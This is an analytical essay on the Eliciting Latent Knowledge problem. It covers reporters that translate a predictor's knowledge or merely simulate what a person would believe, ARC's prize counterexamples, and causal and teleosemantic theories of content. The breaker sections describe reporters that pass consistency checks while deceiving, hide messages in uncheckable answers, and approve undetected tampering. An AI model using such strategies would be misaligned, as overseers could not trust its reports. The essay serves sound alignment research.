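Complexity is the most natural thing to penalize. The human simulator must contain a whole model of how a person thinks about the world, including how robbers behave and how solid objects move. The direct translator needs only a dictionary that matches each human concept to the relevant states of the predictor. The predictor already models how things affect one another, so the translator doesn't need to store that. The translator's description should therefore be shorter, and standard techniques such as weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, might push training towards the translator.

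The counterexample is a predictor whose concepts are very far from ours. Suppose the human simulator takes 1,000,000 bits to write down, and the direct translator has to define 2,000 human concepts in the predictor's terms. These figures are invented, but the layers follow an example from Christiano and colleagues.

| The predictor reasons in terms of | Bits to define one human concept | Length of the translation | Length of the model of the human | Shorter reporter |
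|---|---|---|---|---|
| solid objects | 50 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | direct translator |
| molecules | 300 | 600,000 | 1,000,000 | direct translator |
| atoms | 800 | 1,600,000 | 1,000,000 | human simulator |
| fields | 3,000 | 6,000,000 | 1,000,000 | human simulator |

The model of the human has the same length in every row, because people think in the same way whatever the predictor does. The translation gets longer as the predictor's concepts move away from ours. The two lengths are equal at 500 bits per concept, and beyond that point a penalty on complexity favours the reporter that the developers don't want. (The comparison also depends on the language in which one measures length, a point that comes up again with Kripke.)

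The builder can greatly improve the odds by training a separate reporter for each question. A reporter that answers only whether a diamond is on the pedestal needs one entry of the dictionary, while a human simulator may still need most of its model of the human. In the invented figures, the definition of "diamond" would have to reach 1,000,000 bits before the human simulator became shorter. The breaker can still win, because nothing obvious limits the length of the definition. Christiano and colleagues concede that the example with layers of physics is unrealistic and could not go on for ever, since the physical world has limited complexity, but they think other kinds of mismatch could have the same effect.

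Their Game of Life example has the same structure. The direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each type of object, so doubling the number of cells in each pattern doubles that part of its description. The human simulator stores rules such as "moves diagonally at speed 1", which hardly get longer when the objects get bigger.

### Time and position

Penalizing computation time looks more promising. To answer even one question, the human simulator has to work out what a person would infer from a whole video, while the direct translator can look up a result that the predictor has already computed. But looking it up may be slow. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor with 10¹³ nodes. If the answer depends on one node in a thousand, the direct translator has to read 10¹⁰ of them. A human simulator that needs only 10⁹ steps of inference would be ten times faster.

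The counterexample works only if human inference is easy on the training cases, so the builder can try to include questions that make it hard. The ideal question would require a very long inference from the video, but the predictor would already have worked out the answer. Encrypted messages would not help, because the predictor could not decrypt them either. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that some set of questions would give translation a large enough advantage, and they thought this counterexample left much more room for hope than the earlier ones.

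Another proposal uses the order in which the predictor computes things. The predicted video comes last, and the human simulator needs it, while the direct translator can read earlier states. The builder therefore penalizes the reporter for its own computation and for all the computation the predictor must do to produce the states the reporter reads.

In one example, a thief puts a fake picture in front of the camera, takes the diamond and leaves. Later the picture tears. The direct translator can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. The human simulator can answer only after the predictor has also computed whether the picture will tear, because that determines what a person will believe.

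The breaker changes the order of events so that a very competent thief first tampers with the camera, ensuring that nobody will ever notice anything, and then decides whether to steal the diamond. After the tampering, the predictor has not yet computed whether the diamond will be stolen, but it has already computed that people will think the diamond is safe. A reporter trained to answer early can say "Yes" as soon as there is good reason to think either that the diamond will be there or that a person will believe it is. This rule gives the right answers on easy cases and saves time, but in the competent thief's case it gives "Yes" before the predictor has computed whether the diamond will be stolen.

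Christiano and colleagues also considered penalizing reporters that work with many different predictors. A human simulator works with any predictor from which it can read the video, whereas a reporter that translates what its predictor knows works only with that predictor. The breaker responds with a human simulator that first checks whether it has the expected predictor and outputs nonsense if it doesn't, so it too works with only one predictor and avoids the penalty. The check needs a description of that predictor, but the description might be short even if the predictor is large, just as a few physical laws can govern an enormous number of atoms.

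### Consistent answers

A human simulator treats each case separately, so people might detect it by comparing its answers across cases. For example, two plans may be almost identical except that tampering is visible in one and hidden in the other. If a reporter mentions tampering only where a person could see it, people would have reason to suspect that it is a human simulator.

Christiano and colleagues found a subtler sign of a human simulator in their example of repeated memory reading. The human simulator assigns a 25% chance to the diamond being safe and 25% to tampering. If these were independent, the chance of both would be about 6%, but the human simulator puts it below 1%. It does so because it starts from a video in which the diamond looks safe, and a person who has one explanation for that no longer needs the other. The direct translator assigns 1% and 49%, and about 0.5% to both,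 as expected if they were independent. Training could therefore penalize reporters whose answers show one explanation displacing another.

There is a theoretical reason to think such checks could be powerful. Two suspects questioned in separate rooms find it hard to keep a false story straight, because neither knows what the other has been asked. Complexity theory makes this precise by showing that a weak examiner can verify far more by questioning two powerful witnesses who can't communicate than by questioning one. A reporter is in a similar position when it answers about one case without knowing which others it will be compared with.

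The breaker replies that the reporter could learn specifically to pass the consistency checks. It could start from the human simulator's answers, look for correlations that people would find suspicious, and adjust the answers until those correlations disappear. To adjust them in the right direction, it needs information about where people's expectations are wrong. Running the full predictor many times to get this information would take a lot of computation, but a rough model only twice the size of the human's might catch enough of the errors. If the predictor is a trillion times the size of the human's model, this extra computation is negligible. Such a reporter could even look more consistent than the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight" and leave open the possibility that some consistency check would make honesty the policy that needs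 the least computation.

### What the prizes turned up

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited the public to propose ways to train a reporter that says what a model knows. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each. To win a prize, a proposal only had to survive the counterexamples published so far. The Center then published new counterexamples to the winning ideas.

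One popular idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since the human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same. The counterexample is a human simulator that uses the predictor's state as a random seed, a number from which a program generates random-looking results. When the video would leave a person undecided between a real defence and a tampered camera, the reporter uses some digits from the predictor's state like a coin toss, answering "Yes" for some states and "No" for others. Its answers now vary, as the reward requires, and a person might have believed any of them, but the variation has nothing to do with the diamond. Because this counterexample was already on the list, proposals of this kind received only honorable mentions.

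A better version rewards useful variation. A second AI system tries to use the reporter's answers for some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state, and the reporter scores well if the second system succeeds. Answers chosen by coin toss would be hard for that system to use, but true answers about the vault ought to help it a great deal.

Answers can carry information in ways unrelated to their meaning. For example, the choice between "Yes, it's there" and "It is there, yes" could stand for a digit. Developers can prevent that by allowing only "Yes" or "No", and they can use consistency checks to stop the reporter from inventing answers freely. But a reporter could still carry information in answers that nobody can check, such as answers about what is happening on the dark side of the moon, which is the Center's example. Developers can easily leave out questions about the moon,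 but they have to ask whether somebody has tampered with the camera, and that can be just as impossible to check. The Center considered a reporter's ability to use such answers a substantial further assumption, so it gave these proposals prizes.

Training the reporter to be useful to a person instead would be worse. The human simulator already has the predicted video, and it describes a world that works as people expect and would produce that video. A person could use this description to forecast the video very well, even if the diamond in the description didn't exist.

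Sam Marks won a prize for proposing that a reporter's answers be required to change smoothly. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt and half as long on each attempt after that. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames and nobody can see it happen. The direct translator's answers hardly change between the ninth attempt and the tenth, but the human simulator suddenly switches from "the diamond has gone" to "the diamond is safe". A penalty on sudden changes would catch this if similar situations always corresponded to similar states in the predictor, but they might not. If the predictor stores its picture of the world as a list of sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes the state but greatly changes what it describes, so a direct translator's answers would also have to change suddenly.

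### How likely the failures are

A counterexample in this game shows that a strategy can fail, but not how often it would. *Prizes for ELK proposals* acknowledges that the situations in such counterexamples "may or may not come up in practice". It lists nine features that a new proposal has to cope with at once, unless its author can show that some of them are impossible or can't occur together. They include an arbitrarily large mismatch between the predictor's concepts and ours, easy human inference, and tampering that leaves no trace a person could find. Experiments are needed to find out how often real training produces a predictor with all nine.

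Many of the counterexamples, including the random seed, the hidden messages and the reporter that feigns consistency, also assume that simulating a person is simpler or faster than translating. Because they share this assumption, they are weaker as a group than their number suggests. If real predictors turn out to have concepts close to ours, as in the first two rows of the table, most of these counterexamples fail together.

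The best argument that ordinary training will favour translation is that the predictor has to track the diamond to forecast the video, so it may already contain a state that follows the diamond closely. A reporter could learn to use that state with only a small change. Many machine-learning researchers hold a related view, which the Alignment Research Center discusses in its prize results. They think a system that learns to be honest early in training might stay honest, because each later update is small and switching to a different way of answering would take a big one.

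Several prize-winning proposals tried to make this precise by training a series of predictors, each slightly more capable than the last, with a reporter for each. The first predictor is so simple that translation is clearly the easiest way to answer. For each later predictor, updating that translation should be easier than building a model of a person from scratch.

The breaker replies that predictors may not improve so smoothly. A predictor that models the world as objects may begin to model it as atoms as well, giving the new method only a little weight at first. The dictionary for objects doesn't help with atoms, so the reporter needs a second dictionary all at once, and a human simulator may be easier to add. The reporter could then translate on some questions and simulate people on others, depending on which method the predictor used. A developer who tested it only on questions where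 it translates would not discover the simulation.

I find neither side's argument strong enough to justify a prediction about an actual system. The hopeful argument requires the translation to be shorter than a simulation of a person, and the pessimistic one requires it to be longer. The simulation itself can be shorter if the reporter can reuse a model of people that the predictor already has. This comparison leaves out what a state is about. Two states could both be about the diamond according to some theory of content, but training would treat them very differently if one took 50 bits to find and the other took 3,000,000. To help predict which reporter training favours, a theory of content has to connect what a state is about with how easily a reporter can learn to use it.

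Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. He and his colleagues also described what they would do if they had a powerful system and little time to prepare. They would train many reporters with different regularizers and data, and reject a plan if any one of them reported tampering. A false alarm does little harm, and a reporter that gives a frightening answer where a person would see nothing wrong is probably not simulating a person. This approach needs only one reporter to detect each problem, which is a much weaker requirement than always producing a direct translator. It stops working if training rewards the reporters for disagreeing with each other, since a report of tampering might then not be evidence of tampering.

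### From reporters to explanations

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were most excited by the vaguest approach, which was to reward a reporter for giving consistent answers for the right reason. Both reporters can give consistent answers. The direct translator's are consistent because the predictor's own states are, while the human simulator searches for a story that a person would find coherent. Developers would have to trace the reason for the consistency, and nobody had a good definition of a "reason" in this sense.

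The Center's later work has gone in this direction. According to the overview *Heuristic explanations*, the Center aims to make explanations of a neural network's behaviour mathematically precise, find them automatically, and use them to predict when an unfamiliar input will lead to extreme behaviour. It currently aims to estimate properties of a network's outputs by reasoning about its mechanism, at least as accurately as by running the network on many samples. Sampling is a poor way to find rare failures, because one that occurs once in a billion runs will probably not show up in a million.

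In the vault example, an explanation of this kind might remove the need for a dictionary. Suppose developers could explain why the predicted video shows a diamond in ordinary cases, where it does so because the diamond stays put. If a new plan led to the same video but that explanation no longer accounted for it, they could reject the plan without finding the predictor's concept of a diamond. They would still need to decide which differences in the explanation matter, since a new plan may keep the diamond safe in an unfamiliar way.

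The Alignment Research Center (ARC) reports on its site that one of its researchers called its conceptual and theoretical progress in 2025 the fastest they had seen since joining as an intern in 2022. ARC also drew attention to a series of posts by a former researcher, David Matolcsi, about several obstacles to its plans. Its executive director, who returned in 2026, calls the search for such explanations, and their use against misalignment, "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

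The results so far concern much simpler objects than the vault's predictor. The Alignment Research Center describes fairly general methods that compete with sampling on certain mathematical problems. It also describes a public contest to improve its estimates for random multilayer perceptrons, which are basic layered neural networks with randomly set weights. These networks have learned nothing about the world, so they have no latent knowledge to elicit.

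## Causal theories of content and the disjunction problem

Causal theories of content start from the idea that a state is about whatever causes it. If that is right, developers could learn what a reporter's answers are about by finding out what causes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* motivates the idea with a photograph of one of two identical twins, Judy and Trudy. It is a picture of Judy because she was in front of the camera, even though it looks just as much like Trudy. Likewise, a photograph of the diamond shows the real stone even if a thief owns a perfect copy.

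Philosophers use causal theories to explain meaning that does not come from an agreement between people. A red octagon at a junction means "stop" by such an agreement, and the English word "Yes" gets its meaning in a similar way. A causal theory therefore has to explain what Y is about, where Y is the internal state that makes a reporter answer "Yes" when asked whether the diamond is on the pedestal.

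### Horses, cows and fakes

On the crudest version of the theory, a symbol means whatever reliably causes it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the crude causal theory and explained why it fails. Suppose horses set off a certain mental symbol in somebody, and on a dark night a distant cow sets it off too. Intuitively, the symbol means "horse" and the person has made a mistake. But on the crude theory the symbol means "horse or cow on a dark night", because cows on dark nights are among its causes, and so the thought is true. The theory rules out every other mistake in the same way, because whatever causes the mistake becomes part of the symbol's meaning. This is the disjunction problem (a disjunction is an "or" statement), which goes back to Fodor's *Semantics, Wisconsin style* (1984).

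In the vault, both diamonds and convincing fakes cause Y in the human simulator. On the crude theory, its Y therefore means "diamond or convincing fake" and can never be false. The direct translator's Y can't be false either, because it means "diamond or fake that the predictor mistakes for a diamond". The theory does give the two reporters different contents, but it also implies that the "Yes" was correct even when the owner has lost the diamond.

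Robert Cummins argues in *Covariance II*, a chapter on Fodor's theory, that the problem remains even if only reliable causes count, a restriction meant to exclude cows because they rarely cause thoughts of horses. Any cause becomes reliable if one describes the circumstances in enough detail. Some mistakes are also systematic, as when a person takes every shrew for a mouse. The human simulator's mistakes are systematic too, since it answers "Yes" to every fake that would fool people.

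An unwanted cause need not involve a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" can make someone think of dogs without making them believe anything false. A theory still has to explain why the thought is about dogs and not about the question. Likewise, a mention of diamonds might activate a language model's state for diamonds even though the model has not inferred where any diamond is.

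Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply the problem to neural networks. Researchers have found that large models with different training data arrange their inputs in similar ways, and some take this as evidence that the models are converging on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren reply that these measurements show only that patterns of activity vary together, which doesn't explain why a state represents one thing and not another. Larger models also offer more chances for accidental correlations. Landau and Keren cite Gröger and colleagues, who corrected for this and found that many of the reported similarities disappeared. The same doubt applies to the matching experiments that Søgaard relies on.

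### The learning period

Fred Dretske tried to make room for error by restricting the period in which a state gets its content. His theory uses information instead of causation, which suits the vault better. The predictor works out whether the diamond will stay in place before anybody carries out the plan, and a later event can't cause an earlier state. Dretske requires only that the two go together. On his definition, a state M carries the information that p if

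P( p given M ) = 1

As it stands, this also rules out error, because a state that carries the information that p never occurs when p is false. So Dretske distinguishes the period in which a creature learns from the time after it. Suppose a teacher shows a pupil dogs, foxes and stuffed dogs in good light until the pupil can tell them apart, and a certain state occurs in the pupil only when a dog is present. The state then has the content "dog", and keeps it after the lessons end. If a fox in the mist triggers the state years later, the pupil has mistaken it for a dog.

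Training a reporter on easy cases has the same form, since it continues until the reporter answers "Yes" only when the diamond is there. When the reporter later answers "Yes" to a fake, Dretske can call the answer false. Fodor objected that nobody can say when a child has finished learning a word, but the account fits reporters better because their training ends when the developers stop changing their weights.

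However, the account works only if the lessons contain no errors. Suppose 5,100 of the 10,000 labels in the earlier example are "Yes", including the 100 wrong ones. For a reporter that matches every label, the probability of a diamond given Y is 5,000/5,100, or about 0.98, so on the strict definition Y does not carry the information that there is a diamond. Cummins doubts that real creatures ever learn under conditions that meet this standard.

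Perfect lessons raise a different difficulty. In the easy cases, given Y, the probability that the diamond is there is 1, and so is the probability that a person believes it is there. Among the things a state carries information about, Dretske picks the one that isn't nested in any other, meaning that none of the others carries information about it. But here the diamond's presence and the person's belief each carry information about the other, so the rule doesn't distinguish between them.

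Fodor's main objection is that if the pupil had seen the misty fox just before the lessons ended, it would have set off the same state. We might as well say, then, that the pupil had learned "dog or fox" all along and that the later thought about the fox is true.

To apply this objection to a reporter, suppose the developers had included a case of undetectable tampering on the last day of training. The human simulator would have answered "Yes" and the direct translator "No", so only the human simulator would have behaved like Fodor's pupil. But the tampering would also have fooled the person labelling the case, so training would have rewarded "Yes". If what a teacher would reward determines what is taught, the reporter was taught "diamond or convincing fake", even though every label the developers actually used was correct.

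Developers can reply that they meant diamonds. Dretske can't appeal to intentions in this way, because he wants to explain meaning without assuming that anyone's thoughts already have it. But the developers' intentions affect the reporter only through the cases and the labels, which are the same whichever reporter training produces.

### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution ranks the causes of a symbol by which of them depend on which. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, a symbol "X" means X if:

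1. it is a law that Xs cause "X"s;
2. for anything that is not an X, if things of that kind do cause "X"s, their doing so depends on Xs causing "X"s, and not the reverse;
3. the dependence holds at a single time, so that breaking the link from Xs to "X"s would instantly break the others.

The laws can have exceptions, as those of geology do. Cows on dark nights trigger the symbol "horse" only because they look like horses. If horses didn't trigger it, cows wouldn't either, but horses would still trigger it in someone who had learned to tell the two apart in the dark. The symbol therefore means "horse", and a person who applies it to a cow has made a mistake. The requirement about timing deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so earlier, but salivating isn't a thought about food.

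At first sight, the theory sorts the two reporters as the owner would like. In the human simulator, diamonds produce Y only because they look like diamonds to people. A diamond covered in soot so that no viewer could recognise it would not produce Y, while anything that looked like a diamond still would. The link from diamonds to Y depends on the link from appearances to Y, so Y means something like "a person would think there is a diamond". In the direct translator, fakes produce Y only when they fool the predictor. With a better predictor that was not fooled, fakes would stop producing Y and diamonds would still produce it. The link from fakes to Y therefore depends on the link from diamonds to Y, so Y means "diamond".

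This result depends on changing the rules between the two reporters. Cummins finds the same fault in Fodor's treatment of someone who mistakes shrews for mice. Mice cause a mousy appearance, which causes the symbol "mouse", and shrews trigger the symbol by causing the same appearance. To stop only shrews from triggering it, one has to imagine that they no longer look like mice. To stop both animals, one has to imagine that the appearance no longer triggers the symbol. But one could also imagine that mice catch a disfiguring disease and stop looking mousy. Shrews would then still trigger the symbol, and the dependence that Fodor needs would fail.

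The same changes are possible in both reporters. The "fakes" in the table are those that fool the simulated person (for the human simulator) or the predictor (for the direct translator).

| What changes | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes lose their effect | The simulated person learns to spot them, and diamonds still produce Y | The predictor learns to spot them, and diamonds still produce Y |
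| Diamonds lose their effect | They stop looking like diamonds to the simulated person, and fakes still produce Y | The predictor stops recognising them, and fakes still produce Y |
| The reporter stops using its source | Neither diamonds nor fakes produce Y | Neither diamonds nor fakes produce Y |

If we ask what happens when fakes stop causing Y, Y is about diamonds in both reporters. If we ask instead what happens when diamonds stop causing Y, the human simulator's Y is about what a person would think, and the direct translator's Y is about what the predictor has concluded. This second question separates the reporters, but neither Y is then about the diamond. Cummins admits that he can't refute a defender who stipulates which link to break in each comparison, but he thinks such a defender would no longer be explaining why the symbol means "mouse".

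### What would have to be different

Hilary Putnam raises a related doubt in *A Theory of Reference*. Soldiers cause people to say "soldier", and so do people who pretend to be soldiers. Fodor must deny that if pretenders didn't have this effect, soldiers wouldn't either. Putnam asks what situation we should imagine in which pretenders don't have it. People might recognise every pretender, but that would take extraordinary abilities. A smaller change would be for the word to mean something else, and then soldiers wouldn't cause people to say it either. We can't exclude that situation by requiring the word to keep its meaning, because meaning is what the theory is supposed to explain.

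Putnam's doubt is more serious in the vault, because the fakes that matter there are the ones no person can detect. Jade is a similar case. The name covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which people once couldn't tell apart. Anything that stopped one mineral from causing the thought "jade" would have stopped the other too, so each link depended on the other. Fodor's conditions require the dependence to run only one way, so they fail for both minerals. For the same reason, they fail to make the human simulator's Y mean "diamond" if we hold human abilities fixed.

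Developers would have to turn "if this link broke" into a test they could run. They could replace a diamond in the scene with a fake and see whether the reporter's answer changes. This leaves every link in place, so it isn't quite what Fodor has in mind, but it distinguishes the reporters if the predictor can detect the fake and people can't. As with the trusted operator in the builder's proposal, however, a reporter could pass by simulating someone who knows everything the developers know.

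Researchers could also retrain the reporter with different labels, but this produces a new reporter with a new history, and Fodor requires content to depend on the links that hold now. A retrained reporter that answers "No" to fakes may also have learned a different rule for the original cases.

Editing the reporter is closest to what Fodor describes. Developers would disable one internal connection and see at once which causes still produce Y. To interpret the result, they would need to know whether they had disabled the reporter's access to the predicted video or to the predictor's conclusion about the diamond. Anyone who could tell these apart would already know which reporter they had. (Experimenters can intervene on a network without knowing this, but then they need some other way to interpret what they find.)

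Fodor would reply that a theory can refer to a mechanism without describing it. The theory only requires that some mechanism reliably connects diamonds to Y. Cummins compares this to defining caloric, the fluid scientists once believed heat to be, as whatever increases in a pan of water on a lit stove. The definition picks something out but doesn't explain what it is. In the vault, "whatever makes the reporter answer 'Yes' when the diamond is in plain view" picks out a translation in one reporter and a simulation of a person in the other, so it doesn't help the developers find out which one they have.

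*Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* makes a similar complaint about the theory in general. It argues that Fodor has to show that the laws governing actual thinkers depend on one another in the way he requires, and that considering hypothetical thinkers who meet his conditions isn't enough. A developer has to show the same about an actual reporter.

Cummins also describes a case in which a symbol seems to have a definite meaning even though each of its two causal links depends on the other. A tribe teaches its children to catch mice because it needs one for a potion. Mice are so rare that the children practise on shrews, and one of them, Broomhilda, has never seen a mouse. Shrews set off her symbol only because the lessons are for catching mice, and mice would set it off only because she practised on shrews. Yet the symbol seems to mean "mouse", because the potion requires a mouse and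 a shrew wouldn't work. Reporters are also trained on the available cases for the sake of other cases, so the purpose of the training might fix their content when causal links can't.

### Diamonds or pixels

Causal theories also have trouble explaining how Y could be about the diamond, because the diamond causes Y only through the camera's pixels. If the camera stopped turning diamonds into the usual pixels, those pixels would still cause Y, but if the pixels stopped causing Y, diamonds would no longer cause it either. Fodor's conditions therefore imply that Y is about the pixels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this argument for dogs and the patterns they cast on the eye.

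Real dogs cast many patterns and also bark, so if one pattern stopped triggering the symbol, the others would still connect it to dogs. The link from dogs could also break while every pattern still triggered the symbol. No link is then basic to all the others, so the theory's conditions assign the symbol no meaning. Fodor gave two reasons for thinking that symbols do refer to distal objects on his theory. *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections* (Adams and Aizawa, 1997) disputes them.

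Dretske's later work contains a more promising idea. He imagines a creature that avoids oxygen-rich water using two sensors, one for the magnetic field and one for temperature, either of which can trigger the same internal state. That state correlates with the direction of oxygen-free water but not with either sensor's reading alone. If the creature can also learn new cues, we can't substitute a fixed list of readings for the water either, so the state is about the water.

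The same reasoning would apply to the predictor for a vault with several cameras, a scale and a heat sensor. No single sensor's data would always accompany the predictor's state for the diamond, so the state would be about something further away than the data. But a person's belief also stays the same while the evidence for it varies. People might use the cameras to conclude that the diamond is safe on one day and the scale on another. More routes to the state can therefore show that it isn't about pixels without showing that it is about the diamond rather than what a person would believe.

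Robert Rupert avoids this problem by limiting what a symbol can mean. On his Best Test Theory, a basic term for a natural kind, such as a species or a mineral, refers to the kind whose members trigger it most efficiently. If members of one kind trigger a term in four of six encounters and members of another in three of three, the term refers to the second kind, although the first has triggered it more times. Appearances might trigger Y more efficiently than diamonds or fakes do, since every diamond that triggers Y does so through some appearance. But arguably neither appearances nor convincing fakes are natural kinds, which leaves diamonds as the content of Y in both reporters. This is the right meaning for the owner, but the rule assigns it regardless of how either reporter works.

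### Tracking the truth

Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge is closer to what the owner needs, because it asks whether a belief would change if the facts did. On his account, a person knows that p if and only if:

1. p is true;
2. the person believes that p;
3. if p were not true, the person would not believe that p;
4. if p were true, the person would believe that p.

Nozick takes a belief's content as given, whereas Dretske and Fodor try to explain it. Suppose a reporter's "Yes" counts as the belief that the diamond is on the pedestal. When the diamond is in plain view and the only likely way to lose it is a visible theft, both the direct translator and the human simulator meet Nozick's four conditions for knowledge. When a thief would leave an undetectable fake, the human simulator fails one of those conditions, because it would still say "Yes" if the diamond were gone.

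Nozick's condition can give the wrong result for predictors, depending on how we read the word "would". Suppose a predictor sees someone push the first domino in a long row and knows that nothing will interfere. It infers that the last domino will fall, and it surely knows this. If somebody had reached in and held up the last domino without changing anything the predictor had seen, the predictor would still have expected it to fall. So if we read Nozick's condition as being about such an intervention, it implies that the predictor didn't know the domino would fall.

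Conditional probabilities avoid this. Instead of imagining an intervention, we ask how often the predictor expects a fall among cases where the last domino falls, and how often among cases where it doesn't. A row may stay standing because it has a gap or because nobody pushed it, and the predictor can usually see that. Its expectation then tracks the fall well. For a reporter, the two quantities are

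P( "Yes" given that the diamond is there ), which should be high

P( "Yes" given that the diamond is gone ), which should be low

Both depend on which cases we count. Suppose a vault has 1,000 possible plans. Of these, 900 keep the diamond safe, 60 lead to a visible theft, and 40 lead to a theft that no person could detect. Assume that the predictor gets every case right and that the diamond looks safe whenever it is safe. The direct translator never answers "Yes" when the diamond is gone. The human simulator's record is as follows.

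| Cases counted | "Yes" when the diamond is there | "Yes" when the diamond is gone |
|---|---|---|
| the 960 plans that people can judge | 900 of 900 | 0 of 60 |
| all 1,000 plans | 900 of 900 | 40 of 100 |
| the 940 plans whose video looks safe | 900 of 900 | 40 of 40 |

In training, the human simulator tracks the diamond perfectly. But the vault's search favours plans with good videos, so the owner will mostly consider plans like those in the last row. For those plans, the human simulator always answers "Yes", so its answer carries no information about the diamond. The developers can't measure these rates without labels for the hard cases.

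Tracking also comes in degrees. Y may track the diamond closely and, a little less closely, the weight on the pedestal, the thief's absence and the owner's mood. If we identify Y's content with whatever it tracks, we get a range of more or less probable events instead of one definite meaning.

How definite a representation's content needs to be depends on the purpose. Papic's *The Persistence of Indeterminacy* examines several kinds of theory, including causal and teleosemantic ones, and concludes that none of them isolates what gives a representation its content. In a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Frances Egan points out that the proposed relations connect a mental state to cows and equally to odd alternatives, such as stages in the life of a cow. The owner of the vault can ignore such alternatives, because wherever there is a diamond there is also a stage in the history of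 a diamond, and an answer about one is as useful as an answer about the other. But the owner does need to distinguish a diamond from a convincing fake, since the fake can be on the pedestal when the diamond is not.

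## Teleosemantics and what the reporter was selected for

In causal theories of content, what triggers a state is supposed to determine whether it represents diamonds or convincing fakes. In teleosemantics, content depends instead on what the state, or the system that makes or uses it, was selected to do. The idea comes from biology. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped earlier animals survive. Animals have hearts today because of that pumping, so philosophers call it the heart's selected function. A heart that stops still has the function of pumping, which is why we can say that it has failed.

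A state can fail in the same way. Suppose frogs have a certain visual state because it helped earlier frogs catch prey. If an experimenter flicks a pellet past a frog and this causes the state, the state has failed at its job, and the frog has mistaken the pellet for prey. Pellets can cause the state without becoming part of its content, because they don't explain why frogs have it.

Selection also explains why a map is about a coastline but not the reverse. Each carries as much information about the other, but somebody changed the map to fit the coastline. Training likewise changes a reporter to fit its labels, but doesn't change the diamonds it is asked about.

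Reporters didn't evolve, but most teleosemantic theories count learning as a form of selection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Garson thinks a process counts as selection if it keeps some variants and drops others, even if none reproduces. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains most neural networks, comes close to this. It repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, so connections tend to strengthen if they help the reporter match its labels and weaken if they hinder it.

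Developers might simply say that the reporter's function is the one they designed it for. They built it to report whether the diamond is there, so Y, the state behind its "Yes", is about the diamond. This is the meaning the owner wants, but Y would have it in both a direct translator and a human simulator, since the developers wanted the same thing from both.

### Frog food or small dark things

A state's function is hard to specify exactly. A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving. Fodor imagines a pond where all flies, and only flies, are small, dark and moving. We could say that selection favoured the frog's state for detecting flies, or for detecting small, dark, moving things, and both descriptions explain equally well why frogs survived. But snapping at a pellet is a mistake if the state is about flies, and not if it is about small, dark, moving things.

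Selection also works through long chains of effects. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a change in the haemoglobin of some antelopes lets them take up more oxygen. They can then climb higher, where they find better grass, stay healthier and have more offspring. Each of these effects helps the change spread, so any of them could be its function.

Karen Neander and Ruth Millikan pick out different points in the chain. Neander looks at the system that produces the state, here the frog's visual system, which responds to size, darkness and movement. It can't detect whether a thing is nutritious, so selection can't have favoured it for doing so. On her theory the state means roughly "something small, dark and moving", so the pellet doesn't make it false. Errors are still possible, since a frog with brain damage may try to catch the experimenter's hand or its own leg.

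Millikan looks at the system that uses the state, which in the frog is the mechanism that shoots out the tongue. That mechanism's job is to feed the frog, and in the past it did so only when there was food. The state therefore means "frog food here", and it is false when a pellet causes it. The maker and the user of a signal can also be separate animals. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors only when there was danger, so the slap means danger, even if many slaps are false alarms.

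The two theories give different results in a story by Paul Pietroski. Some colour-blind creatures, the kimu, acquire a mutation that produces a brain state, B, in response to red. They enjoy this state, so they climb a hill each morning to see the red sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, B means that there are no snorf around, while on Neander's it means red. Pietroski finds Millikan's result absurd, since the kimu might never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag.

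Millikan accepts the result. She distinguishes what a state represents from what causes it, and points out that a tortoise could never think of food as food if it could represent only what it can see.

### Who uses the answer

The human simulator is much like the kimu. It responds to how the vault would look to a person, which in training went together with the diamond being safe. It would respond the same way to a convincing fake when the diamond is not safe, just as the kimu responds to a red flag.

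On Neander's theory, the two reporters' answers have different contents. Training can't have favoured the human simulator for detecting diamonds that people can't tell from fakes, so its Y is about what a person would believe. The direct translator responds to the predictor's conclusion, which changes when a fake replaces the diamond, so its Y can be about the diamond.

Neander holds that if selection favoured responding to a near thing as a means of responding to a far thing, and not the reverse, the state is about the far thing. A frog's response to light is therefore about prey, because light from a pellet brings no meal. The rule doesn't extend to the human simulator, because its training didn't favour responding to appearances as a means of responding to diamonds. Responding to appearances was rewarded because the person writing the label had responded to them too, so the reporter would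 have received full marks for reporting a diamond when there was only a perfect fake.

Millikan's theory gives a different answer, which depends on who the user is. The owner uses the answers to accept or reject plans, and this protects the diamond only if the diamond is safe when the answer is "Yes". If the owner is the user, Y means that the diamond is safe, and the human simulator's "Yes" to a fake is false, as the owner would agree.

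But the owner's success played no part in shaping the reporter. Beavers slap the water today because earlier slaps saved other beavers, whereas the reporter has its present weights because they reduced the error on the labels. Those weights would be the same even if every owner had later lost their diamond. During training, the only user was the calculation that compared each answer with its label. That calculation works properly whenever the answer and label agree, so if it is the user, Y is about the label.

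A defender of Millikan could appeal to a longer history of selection. Developers may withdraw reporters whose owners lose their diamonds and base new reporters on the ones that did well. The owners' success would then help to explain why a certain kind of reporter exists. But developers can only react to losses that somebody discovers. A reporter that approves a theft nobody notices will stay on the market, so this selection doesn't favour reporters that detect such thefts.

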